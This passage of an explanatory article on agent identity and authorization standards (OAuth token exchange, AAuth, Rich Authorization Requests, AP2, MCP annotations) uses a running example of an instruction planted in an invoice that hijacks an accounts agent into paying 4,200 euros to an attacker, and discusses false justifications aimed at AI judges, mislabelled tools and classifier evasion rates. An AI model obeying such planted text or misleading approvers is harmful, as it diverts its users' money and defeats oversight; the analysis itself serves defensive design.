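In their slides for that meeting, the chairs wrote "No call for adoption yet", because the group wanted to finish older documents first. After the discussion, they promised a call soon. By 9 September, WIMSE had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a working group version. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the document, which is still an Internet-Draft. Kasselman is one of the group's chairs.

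### NIST's questions and principles

The concept paper that NIST published in February consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity must contain, whether the identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries. They also asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

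The paper lists SPIFFE among the standards under consideration, alongside MCP, OAuth and OpenID Connect. It also lists SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), which organizations use to create and remove accounts across many systems. A company could use SCIM to remove a retired agent's identity from all its systems, though SCIM does not authenticate anyone. The paper's possible use cases are office work, security analysis and software development.

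In its August post, NIST says each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Short-lived agents need equally short-lived credentials. NIST warns against running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's own account, because the agent then impersonates the employee and the company can no longer prove who did what.

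NIST followed this on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In its August post, NIST had promised that the next one would set out principles for durable designs. Both are blog posts, so they are not binding.

### Signed requests to websites

These methods work best where the agent and the service already have an arrangement, such as trust in the same issuing authority. Suppose the accounts agent visits a supplier's public website to download a missing invoice. The website has no prior relationship with the company or with Example Assistant. It receives a label naming the visiting program, which any other program can copy, and a network address, which may belong to a cloud provider with thousands of customers.

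Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing, lets automated visitors sign their requests.

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a directory on its own web domain.
2. The agent adds a signature to each request, along with the address of the directory. The signature covers the name of the website and has an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
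4. The website applies its own rules. It might allow signed requests from assistant.example up to a certain rate, for example.

The signature covers the name of the website the request is meant for, so another site that receives a request from the agent cannot reuse it to impersonate the agent on the supplier's website. As with client metadata documents, the agent's identity depends on control of a domain. If the maker of Example Assistant runs all copies and signs with one key, the website can tell that a request came from Example Assistant, but not which copy sent it or which employee or employer it was sent for.

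A valid signature shows that a request comes from someone whose key is published on a particular domain, but gives no reason to trust the domain's owner. An attacker can buy a new domain and sign every request correctly. A missing signature doesn't show that the caller is a person, because an agent using a person's browser and password can leave it out. NIST acknowledges that businesses may struggle to tell consumers' agents from people when consumers share their credentials.

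Web Bot Auth and WIMSE's signed requests both build on the HTTP Message Signatures standard, but Sheffer told the July meeting that the two efforts are not aligned. An agent that calls company systems and also visits public websites may therefore have to sign requests in two ways.

### What an identifier cannot show

The 4,200-euro payment would pass every check in this section. The program's files match the approved version, the credential is current and the agent has the right private key. The planted instruction changed only the text the model read. An issuing system could include the model's name and version in its evidence, but the same version follows different instructions depending on what it reads.

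A model that has no access to the key can't leak it, but a hijacked agent can still use the key to sign a harmful request. In *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, a mailing list reply to Sheffer, Bu recommends separating the component that uses credentials from the one that plans in natural language. The credential component could then enforce a narrower policy even if a prompt injection has compromised the planner. This would stop the payment only if the policy included a relevant restriction, such as a list of approved bank accounts.

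An identifier also does not establish who will be accountable for the agent later. Suppose the supplier complains three weeks afterwards that the money never arrived. The credential expired at 10:00 that Monday, and the program named run-0412 no longer exists. Anyone who kept the signed request and the credential may still be able to verify the signature. But the supplier depends on the company's own records to find out who started the run and who approved the software. A website that received a Web Bot Auth signature has only a domain name, which may have changed owners since.

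Flanagan gives the example of an agent that exceeds the budget for a trip. Records of who was involved and what authority each party had would help someone assign responsibility, but even with complete records, who pays would depend on contracts and the law.

### The privacy objection

Identifying agents can expose the people who use them. Flanagan compares a person who visits several airline websites with one who asks an agent for a cheap flight to a job interview, telling it to accommodate a medical condition and keep the trip secret from their employer. The instructions to the agent reveal much more than the website visits do. If services could recognize the same agent in different places, they could combine their information about its user, much as advertisers track people across websites.

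One reply is that a service often needs proof of authority rather than a name. Flanagan points out that a service can verify an agent's permission to act without learning who granted it. The payments server might only need to know that someone in the accounts department is authorized to approve payments of up to 5,000 euros.

Kasselman and colleagues propose limiting the information each service receives. Tokens should contain as little personal information as possible and work at only one service. Where possible, a token should be a meaningless string that the service exchanges for details at the authorization server, which can control what it discloses. Services should log a token's identifier or hash, not the whole token.

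These measures reduce the exposure, but they conflict with other parts of the same draft. Kasselman and colleagues give each agent a single stable identifier and want auditors to be able to trace its actions across services. The same identifier would also let two services combine their records about the agent's user. OpenID Connect partly solves this problem for people by having the identity provider give each service a different identifier for the same user. A company could do something similar for its agents and keep the list that links the identifiers, but an outside auditor would then depend on the company for that list.

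How much an identifier reveals also depends on who runs the agent. The identifier of a company with 300 employees may show only that the agent is acting for one of them, while the identifier of someone who runs a personal agent at home under their own domain shows exactly who that person is.

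## How is a user's authority passed on to agents, and from one agent to the next?

When the payments server calls the bank, it uses a separate token, which may show only that the payments server is calling. In that case, the bank cannot tell which employee the payment is for, or that an agent is involved. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out a way to carry this information from one service to the next. It has been on the IETF's standards track since 2020.

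### Impersonation and delegation

Jones and colleagues distinguish two ways for a program to use someone else's authority. In impersonation, the program's token identifies only the user, so the service that receives it cannot distinguish the program from the user. In delegation, the token identifies the user and the program separately, so the service can see that the program is acting for the user.

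If the accounts agent impersonates the employee and sends 4,200 euros to the wrong account, the payments server's log shows the employee as the sender, and the employee will struggle to prove otherwise. With delegation, the log shows that the agent sent the money on the employee's behalf. Impersonation is simpler to introduce because services designed only for users need no changes. The authorization server can still limit the agent's access by restricting the token to a few operations, a short time or a single use.

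### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose the company splits the work between two agents. The accounts agent reads the invoices and hands each payment to a payment agent, which calls the payments server. They all rely on the authorization server login.example. Leaving out times and serial numbers, the accounts agent calls the payment agent with this token:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
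  "aud": "https://payment-agent.example",
  "sub": "employee-0194",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" },
  "scope": "payments:create"
}
```

The first `sub` (subject) is the person whose authority the token carries. The `act` (actor) field identifies the program using that authority.

The payments server would reject this token because it has the wrong audience, so the payment agent exchanges it for a new one.

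1. The payment agent authenticates itself to login.example and sends the token it received, to show whose authority it wants to use.
2. It adds a token that identifies itself as the new actor, and names the payments server as the service it wants to call.
3. login.example validates both tokens and applies its policy. The employee's token may contain a `may_act` field that states in advance who may act for the employee.
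4. If the policy allows the exchange, login.example issues a token for the payments server. In an example from Jones and colleagues, such a token lasts one minute.

The new token has one `act` field inside another:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://pay.example",
  "sub": "employee-0194",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" }
  },
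  "scope": "payments:create"
}
```

The outer `act` is the current actor, and the most deeply nested one is the earliest. A third agent would add another layer.

Much of this is optional. The authorization server decides whether to include the actor in the token, so an agent that asks for delegation may get a token that identifies only the employee. The server's operators also decide whether programs must authenticate before exchanging a token. If authentication isn't required, anyone who steals one token may be able to trade it for others.

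### What a service may conclude from earlier actors

When the payments server decides whether to allow the payment, it may consider the employee, the payment agent and the token's other top-level fields, such as its scope. It must ignore the accounts agent, because Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only" and exclude them from access decisions.

Suppose the company's security staff discover that a planted instruction has hijacked the accounts agent. They want the payments server to refuse every payment that agent was involved in. The agent's name is in the token, but a server that follows the RFC cannot use that name as grounds to refuse a payment. The staff can tell login.example to stop exchanging the agent's tokens, but this does not affect tokens that login.example has already issued. One benefit of the RFC's rule is that an agent cannot gain access just because a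 more trusted agent appears earlier in the chain.

The earlier entries are also only as reliable as the server that wrote them, because the RFC does not require the earlier agents to sign anything. Several Internet-Drafts try to address these limitations. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one consistent way to represent actors across token types and to state each actor's entity type. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for extending and validating a chain over successive exchanges. It defines six variants, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether a service can verify it.

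### Attenuation

Attenuation means the rights at each hop must be a subset of the rights at the previous hop. If *R₁*, *R₂* and *R₃* are the sets of operations permitted after the first, second and third hops, then *R₁ ⊇ R₂ ⊇ R₃*. In the table, Example Supplies is one of the company's approved suppliers, and the limits are per payment.

| Hop | Attenuation holds | Attenuation fails |
|---|---|---|
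| Employee to accounts agent | Any approved supplier, up to 5,000 euros | Any approved supplier, up to 5,000 euros |
| Accounts agent to payment agent | Any approved supplier, up to 2,000 euros | Any approved supplier, up to 2,000 euros |
| Payment agent to scheduling agent | Example Supplies only, up to 1,250 euros | Example Supplies only, up to 3,000 euros |

In the failing case, the payment agent could pay at most 2,000 euros itself, so it had no right to give the scheduling agent a limit of 3,000. A check against the employee's original grant of 5,000 euros alone would have allowed the 3,000 limit because it is the lower amount.

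Attenuation does not cap the total across agents. If the employee allows 5,000 euros for the week, the accounts agent could give two other agents a weekly limit of 5,000 each. Each limit is valid because it does not exceed the accounts agent's own, but together the two agents could spend 10,000 euros unless some service keeps a shared count.

RFC 8693 suggests restricting scopes and lifetimes to prevent abuse, but it does not require each exchange to narrow the rights. Such a requirement would be impractical when a later service needs rights that the earlier parties lack. At a July meeting on agent communication, Justin Richer said that attenuation, the narrowing of rights, is often an expansion of rights within a limited scope, according to the IETF's minutes (2026). Hardt (2026) gives an example in *AAuth Protocol*, a proposed authorization protocol for agents, in which a flight-booking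 service needs a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the traveller nor the traveller's agent could do directly.

The payments server likewise instructs the bank with the company's own banking credentials, which the employee never holds. If a strict subset rule applied to this hop, the employee would need direct access to the company's bank account to pass it on, and every agent in the chain would then hold that access too, giving the agents more power than they need.

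Letting a service add its own rights has a drawback, however. The payments server would combine its own authority with someone else's request, as Hardy's compiler did when it overwrote the billing file. Some other check then has to establish that the employee's request justifies using the bank credentials.

### Combining identity, policy, consent and delegation

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict rule, under which authority can only narrow at each hop. The Internet-Draft, dated 6 July, describes how to combine existing OAuth mechanisms with several proposed extensions, including four companion drafts. Its five authors, including Parecki, work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta.

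The process begins with a single agent. Suppose the payments service belongs to another company.

1. The employee signs in at the employer's identity provider, which vouches for the employee to the payments service's authorization server. The draft builds on ID-JAG for this.
2. The agent authenticates itself and submits a policy for what it wants to do, written in Rego, a language for access rules. The policy might allow payments to approved suppliers up to 5,000 euros.
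3. The authorization server checks that the policy is safe to run, because a malicious agent could submit one that overloads the policy engine or leaks data.
4. The employee opens a consent page, reads a description of the operation and confirms it. The authorization server signs a record of what the page displayed, how the employee confirmed and when.
5. The agent receives a token with the policy and the consent record, and the payments server evaluates the policy at each request.

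To delegate to the payment agent, the accounts agent sends the authorization server its own token, the payment agent's identifier, a narrower policy and a signed statement of the delegation. The server checks that the new policy is a subset of the old one, adds its own signature and issues a token to the payment agent. Much simplified, the token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "employee-0194",
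  "act": { "sub": "payment-agent" },
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "rego_policy",
      "policy": "(approved suppliers, up to 2,000 euros)" },
    { "type": "authorization_evidence",
      "displayed_content": "Pay approved suppliers up to 5,000 euros",
      "as_signature": "(authorization server's signature)" }
  ],
  "delegation_chain": [
    { "delegator_id": "accounts-agent",
      "delegatee_id": "payment-agent",
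      "delegator_signature": "(accounts agent's signature)",
      "as_signature": "(authorization server's signature)" }
  ]
}
```

Here the payments server can verify the earlier hop itself. Each entry has two signatures, so neither the accounts agent nor the authorization server can widen the delegation alone.

The subset check is harder for policies than for lists of scopes. A server can compare two lists by looking for a label in the new list that is missing from the old one, but to compare two policies it has to establish that no possible request would pass the new policy and fail the old one. This is easy for simple limits on amounts, but may not be for policies that combine times, payees and outside data.

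The consent record proves that the employee approved a sentence on a screen. Software converts between that sentence and the Rego policy, and a valid signature does not show that the two mean the same thing. The record may also be hours old by the time a third agent relies on it, so the draft advises companies to set a maximum age. Because services may log the record, Liu and colleagues recommend operation identifiers over descriptions that could contain personal data. This protects employees' privacy but makes the record less useful as evidence of what they understood.

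Liu and colleagues trust the agent's program but not its language model. The model can't change the approved policy, but it can choose any action the policy allows. A policy that limits only the supplier and the amount would still allow the 4,200-euro payment to the planted bank account.

Companies can also adopt the framework in stages. At the lowest stage, an agent vouches for its own identity and uses a fixed token configured in advance, with no consent step when it runs. Readers therefore learn little about a company's safeguards if it says that it uses the framework but not which stage it has reached.

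### Why revocation is harder than issuing

An authorization server can issue a token in one step, but revoking a user's authority requires finding every token derived from that authority and notifying every service that might accept one.

Token exchange makes revocation harder because it creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Jones and colleagues explain that an implementation may revoke the new token when the old one is revoked, but the protocol does not do this. The new token may also outlast the old one.

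- At 9:00 the accounts agent receives its token.
- At 9:50 the payment agent exchanges it for a token that lasts until 10:50.
- At 9:55 an administrator withdraws the employee's authority.
- At 10:40 a third agent exchanges the payment agent's token for one that lasts until 11:40.

The third agent can still make payments an hour and 45 minutes after the administrator's decision. If login.example handles every exchange, it can refuse the one at 10:40. But if the third agent belongs to another company, that company's authorization server may have no record of the change.

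Services that receive tokens often can't detect that one has been revoked. Hardt points out that a service normally checks a token's signature with a stored copy of the issuer's public key, and that check doesn't show whether the issuer has since revoked the token. The service gets this information only if someone sends it a message, and the sender needs to know which services to contact. Hardt's protocol includes such messages but falls back on token expiry, and Hardt advises anyone who needs immediate termination to issue shorter-lived tokens. With shorter-lived tokens, agents must contact the authorization server more often and stop working sooner if it goes down.

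When agents work across organizations, each organization also has to decide whose revocation messages to believe, since a false one could shut down a legitimate agent. Liu and colleagues leave this, key distribution, and liability to agreements between the organizations. At the July meeting, Pamela Dingle said that starting a session is easy and revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available. A short-lived agent may have handed its work to other agents and shut down before anyone tries to stop it.

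### Hardt's case against OAuth's foundation

Hardt wrote the OAuth 2.0 standard and now argues that it is a poor base for agents. In *Software Is Changing*, Hardt says this view came from adding authorization to an MCP server.

An OAuth client has no identity of its own. Each authorization server issues it a separate identifier, so an identifier from Google isn't valid at GitHub. Client metadata documents already solve part of this problem in MCP, but they identify only the product, not the running agent. Workload identity identifies the running agent, but Hardt objects that it works only within one organization's trust domain.

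Second, developers of traditional software know in advance which services it will call, whereas agents find services as they run and may need a decision long after the user has left. Third, a scope does not express a purpose, so a token with permission to read mail looks the same whether the agent is summarizing the mailbox or copying all of it. Fourth, bearer tokens and API keys work for anyone who steals them.

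Hardt's alternative is AAuth, which uses three kinds of token.

| Token | Who issues it | What it establishes | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent token | The agent's provider | This agent holds this key | 24 hours (recommended) |
| Resource token | The service the agent wants to use | This agent has asked for this access here | 5 minutes |
| Auth token | The user's "person server" or the service's own "access server" | This agent may have this access | 1 hour |

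The person server represents the user. It stores the user's decisions and can contact the user with questions. An access server applies the rules of the service that the agent wants to use. In the accounts office, a first payment would go like this:

1. The payment agent signs its request and includes its agent token.
2. The payments server refuses, and returns a resource token that states what access the request needs.
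3. The agent takes the resource token to the employee's person server.
4. The person server checks it and asks the employee if necessary. It then issues an auth token, or obtains one from the payments server's access server if there is one.
5. The agent repeats its signed request with the auth token.

All three tokens are useless without the agent's private key, which the agent uses to sign each request. The signature covers the type of request, the host and the path, so a thief cannot turn a signed request to read a file into a request to delete it. The signature also includes the time it was made, and by default a server rejects signatures more than 60 seconds old.

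These defaults are not enough for payments. The basic signature does not cover the body of the request, which would normally contain the account number and the amount. A service can require agents to sign a digest of the body, and the payments server should do so. Someone who captures a signed request could also resend it within the 60 seconds and trigger a second payment, unless the server keeps a record of recent requests. The draft permits servers to keep this record but does not require it.

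AAuth also limits what a chain discloses about the user. A server may not copy the user's identifier from one hop's token into the next, and person servers should give each service a different identifier for the same person. If the server that issues the next token has no bank-specific identifier for the employee, the token lists only the agents. This protects the employee's privacy, but the bank's own log would not show whom the payment was for.

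### Missions

A mission is an ordinary-language description of what the agent intends to do. *AAuth-Mission* (2026), an April draft, explains that missions use ordinary language because the agent does not know in advance which services or scopes it will need. In Hardt's example, an agent proposes to plan a trip to Japan for two adults on a budget of around $5,000, and to suggest an itinerary before booking.

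The user can question or change the proposal before approving it. The person server then fixes the approved text by computing its hash, and the agent gives services the hash but not the text. Each time the agent needs a new token, the person server compares the request with the mission and with a log of the agent's earlier requests. Hardt uses this check instead of the subset rule, so the person server can approve a hop that needs new rights if it fits the mission.

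The substitute has gaps. Missions are optional, and without one, a service that calls another service may get its token from an access server alone, with nobody representing the user. Judging whether a request fits a description is also less predictable than comparing amounts, and one person server might accept a request that another rejects. Hardt allows the judge to be a person or an AI, and a hijacked agent could write a justification designed to mislead an AI judge. The draft tells developers to treat such text as untrusted and to clean it before display, but cleaning removes malicious code without removing plausible false claims.

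Missions make revocation easier because the employee can cancel one mission instead of finding every token issued under it. The person server must then refuse new requests under that mission and should revoke the outstanding tokens. Any service it fails to reach may keep accepting a token for up to an hour.

At the July meeting, Ted Hardie warned that a token that links a request to a mission is different from one that authorizes an action, and he wanted to keep the two separate. An AAuth auth token can contain both a scope and a mission's hash, so a careless developer might treat the hash as permission, even though the service cannot read the hashed mission.

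### The case for extending OAuth

At a June meeting of the OAuth group, Pieter Kasselman argued for extending OAuth mainly because practical work on existing deployments could unblock people soon, while replacing infrastructure could take nearly a decade. Kasselman accepted that a bigger overhaul might be necessary in the long run, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). George Fletcher told the same meeting that agents need a more capable delegation mechanism than `sub` and `act`, but suggested adding it in layers so that simple uses stay simple.

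The technical case is that OAuth already has an extension, or at least a proposal, for each of Hardt's objections.

| Objection | In AAuth | In OAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Clients have no identity of their own | Each agent has an identifier and a key | Client metadata documents and workload credentials |
| Agents need decisions in the middle of a task | Any server can reply "pending" while it asks someone | Step-up authorization, and the consent step that Liu and colleagues use |
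| Scopes do not express a purpose | Missions | Detailed policies and signed consent records |
| Stolen bearer tokens work for anyone | Signed requests | DPoP, an existing standard that ties a token to a key |

The disagreement is therefore more about whether the system a developer assembles from these pieces is sound than about whether OAuth can do these things. Liu and colleagues list ten specifications besides OAuth, some mandatory and some optional, so two companies could choose different sets. The blog post *Mission architecture on AAuth* argues that AAuth's pending replies suit a long approval conversation better than OAuth's browser redirects, which weren't designed for one.

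AAuth is more uniform, but its fuller modes need person servers and sometimes access servers, which few organizations run today. Hardt therefore proposes gradual adoption, in which a service can begin by checking agents' signatures or by wrapping its existing OAuth tokens so that they work only with a signed request. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), the April version of the draft, calls OAuth the right choice where pre-registered clients, redirects, bearer tokens and fixed scopes work well.

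### Deployments and current status

OAuth has far more deployments. MCP's authorization is built on it, and Okta, Anthropic and Microsoft already support the enterprise extension. But these deployments show that OAuth can give an agent access to a tool, which is easier than passing authority through several agents. At a meeting in June, Fletcher asked how many of the recent drafts on agents anyone had deployed, and the minutes record no answer. Hardt said at the same meeting that AAuth had three deployments and four more on the way, but he didn't name them in the recorded discussion.

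AAuth reached its tenth numbered revision in August. It is still an individual Internet-Draft that no working group has adopted, although the OAuth group's chair was open to discussing it in that group before deciding whether it needs its own group. The proposed OAuth charter that the IETF circulated includes new mechanisms for "complex delegation".

OAuth may adopt some of AAuth's ideas anyway. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that on 14 September the OAuth group discussed Richer's proposal to tie OAuth tokens to signed requests. The proposal uses HTTP Message Signatures, as AAuth does. If the group adopts it, the main remaining technical differences between OAuth and AAuth will be how agents get their identities and whether a server should evaluate each request against a mission.

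## Can permission be limited to one specific action?

A token with the scope payments:create covers both payments the accounts agent has to make on Monday morning. One is 1,250 euros to Example Supplies at its usual bank account, and the other is 4,200 euros to the account named in the planted instruction.

The payments server's operators could define narrower scopes, but not one for every combination of payee and amount. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) describes scopes as sufficient for reading a user's profile, but not for transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. A developer who wants more precision can put the details in the token request, have the user sign them, or ask the user to approve each call as the agent makes it.

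### Describing the payment in the request

Rich Authorization Requests, an IETF standard, defines the `authorization_details` field that Liu and colleagues use to carry their policies. The client fills the field with a structured description of what it wants to do:

```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "locations": ["https://pay.example"],
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1250.00" },
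    "creditorName": "Example Supplies",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(the supplier's account number)" }
  }
]
```

The authorization server shows these details to the employee and asks for consent. It then makes the approved details available to the payments server, usually inside the token. If the agent tries to use this token to send 4,200 euros to a different account, the payments server can compare the call with the token and refuse the payment.

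The `type` determines which other fields the client may use. An authorization server must reject a request with an unknown type or field, so a misspelled limit causes an error instead of producing a token without the limit. The employee can supply missing details on the consent page, such as which of the company's accounts to pay from.

Developers still have to write the details carefully, because a request covers every combination of the values within one object. A client that lists "read" and "write" next to "contacts" and "photos" is requesting all four combinations. To request read access to contacts and write access only to photos, it has to send two separate objects. There is also no standard way to tell which of two requests is broader, since "write" includes "read" at some services and not at others. An authorization server therefore needs separate rules for each type before it can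 check that one agent is passing on less authority than it holds.

A token for an exact payment may still work more than once. In the example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, the token lasts an hour, so the agent could pay Example Supplies 1,250 euros several times unless the payments server records the token's first use.

The standard is harder to use when client and service have no prior arrangement, as is common in MCP, because each service defines its own types and the standard gives it no way to publish a description of them. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes such descriptions and an error response for requests with too little detail. The MCP challenges described earlier specify scopes, so a client that has just discovered the payments server would not learn from them that it should name a bank account.

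None of this helps if the agent read the planted instruction before it requested the token. The request would then contain the attacker's account number, and the authorization server would issue a token for exactly that payment. Only the employee could still stop it, by refusing on the consent page.

### Signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) attaches the user's approval to the order as a signed document called a mandate. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two linked mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Older descriptions, such as one from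 PayPal, use the names "cart mandate" and "intent mandate".

Suppose the agent orders printer paper from an online shop while the employee is at their desk.

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a description of the order.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the shop's signed description, which ties it to this order.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in the employee's wallet app, displays the drafts. The employee approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both.
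4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which might be the wallet company. The credential provider checks the mandate, consults the card network if necessary, and releases a payment token.
5. The agent sends the payment token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the employee approved the same order that it signed.
6. The shop's payment processor checks the Payment Mandate and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

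The shop can verify that the employee approved these items at this price. If the bank that issued the card receives the Payment Mandate, it can verify the payee and the amount without seeing the list of items. Neither can verify that the agent chose what the employee asked for.

AP2 also covers purchases when the user is away, such as buying a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The user signs "open" mandates, which contain limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The shop and the credential provider check that the order falls within the limits. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the limits can include permitted payees, a price range, a total budget and dates. A total budget can be enforced only if whoever checks it also keeps track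 of earlier purchases.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and treats every agent and language model as a potential attacker. A trusted surface must therefore run on ordinary, predictable code, not a model. The signed limits cap the damage a hijacked agent can do, but they don't stop it from choosing the worst product that satisfies them. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which discusses an earlier AP2 prototype, similarly describes the protocol as still relying on a model's reasoning, which planted text can influence.

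A hijacked agent might also use one open mandate for two orders at different shops. AP2 forbids an agent to present the mandate again until it has a receipt rejecting the first attempt, but AP2 relies on the predictable part of the agent's own software to enforce this rule. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to.

The value of a signature also depends on who holds the key. In one arrangement, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with the key for that credential. In the other, the company that makes the agent runs the approval screen and signs with its own key. Merchants then rely on the agent maker's word that the user agreed, so each merchant has to decide which agent makers to trust.

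AP2 would probably make it much harder to divert the payment. The money goes to a merchant that has signed the order, and planting text in an invoice does not give an attacker the supplier's signing key. But AP2 is designed for online checkouts, and the accounts office's invoices arrive unsigned by mail.

### What an approval prompt has to show

Asking the employee to approve each call as it comes up requires no new kind of token. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Whether the person can make a sensible decision depends on what the approval prompt contains and who wrote each part of it.

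| Part of the prompt | Who supplies it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's name and description | The MCP server | A dishonest server describes a payment as a balance check |
| Payee, account and sum | The model, through the call's arguments | A hijacked agent chooses harmful values, though the client can still show them accurately |
| Reason for the call | The model | A hijacked agent gives a false but plausible reason |
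| Follow-up question during the call | The MCP server | A dishonest server asks for information it does not need |
| Comparison with earlier payments | The company's own software | The records are out of date, or the attacker has changed them too |

The follow-up question is possible because an MCP server can respond to a call by requesting more input from the user, in a message the server writes.

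Approval based on a summary written by the agent is weak evidence of consent. An agent that has followed the planted instruction might tell the employee that it is paying 4,200 euros for a supplier's invoice, to the supplier's new account. The employee has no reason to doubt this, so clicking "allow" only repeats the agent's mistake. An approval prompt that takes the arguments directly from the call is better, because the agent cannot show one account number and pay another. But few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart, so the employee also needs a fact that did not come from the agent, such as a warning that the company has never paid this account before.

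### How often people approve without reading

The best data come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command.

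Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, which automatically reviews each call, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six commands that the classifier missed, and 110 commands got past both.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful. But people who know they are being watched usually take more care, and the commands were obviously dangerous. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and it published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The exact percentages may not carry over to accounts staff, who deal with payees and sums instead of commands. Still, a changed account number is harder to notice than a command that deletes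 files, so there is little reason to expect accounts staff to do much better.

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. This proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may have more opinions about plans, but the rejections show that people will read and refuse a request when it is infrequent and substantial. In the accounts office, one list of the week's payments, with new bank accounts marked, might get more attention than 40 separate prompts.

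Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safer alternative, a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the system. The sandbox takes more work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability.

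Since August 2026, Claude Code has used the classifier by default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic reports that an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against any of three recent Claude models with the classifier on. Even after improvements, the classifier missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, designed to defeat it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

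A classifier may well stop more bad calls than a tired employee does, but when it lets a payment through, no person has agreed to that payment. A company that must prove an employee authorized each transfer would still need the employee's approval, or a limit the employee set beforehand.

### Tools that label themselves

If people can read only a few prompts carefully, the client has to choose which calls to ask about. MCP lets a server help by attaching annotations to its tools. In a blog post from March, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four that describe behaviour:

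| Annotation | Value if the server does not set it | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing | False | Skip the prompt if true |
| `destructiveHint`: its changes may destroy something | True | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint`: repeating a call is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside parties or content | True | Check the results for hostile text if true |

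The default values classify every unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. Many servers ship without labels, so a client that followed the defaults strictly would show the user a great many prompts. Clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Otherwise, a malicious server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and the client would run it without asking. When contributors first discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation that it could not trust. They compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. A client can still safely act on an untrusted annotation that makes it more cautious, since a false warning only adds a prompt, but it is dangerous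 to skip a check because of one.

The specification does not settle which servers deserve trust. A company can reasonably trust labels from servers it runs. But Model Context Protocol reports that most clients trust every server the user installs. It also reports that clients most often use the annotations to trigger approval prompts, and that no client displays them in those prompts.

Even an accurate label describes a tool, not a particular call. The payments server would label make_payment the same way for the 1,250-euro payment and the 4,200-euro one. A label on one tool also can't reflect what the agent's other tools can do. The March post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, which together leave an agent open to data theft. A mail-reading tool may be harmless until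 the user adds another tool that can send data out. Several open proposals would add labels to help clients notice such combinations, and an MCP interest group is reviewing them together.

### Permission before the facts are known

Exact permission requires someone to know the action in advance, but people often use agents because they do not yet know what action is needed. At 9:00 on Monday, the employee has not read the invoices, and would have to do most of the work to list every payee, account and sum before the agent started.

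The company could wait until the agent has read the invoices and then ask the employee to approve each exact payment. The employee would see the relevant details but would also get the long series of prompts that people stop reading. Alternatively, the employee could approve limits in advance in a single decision, but the 5,000-euro limit would still allow the diverted payment. Hardt's missions avoid fixed limits, but a person or a model has to judge whether each request fits the mission.

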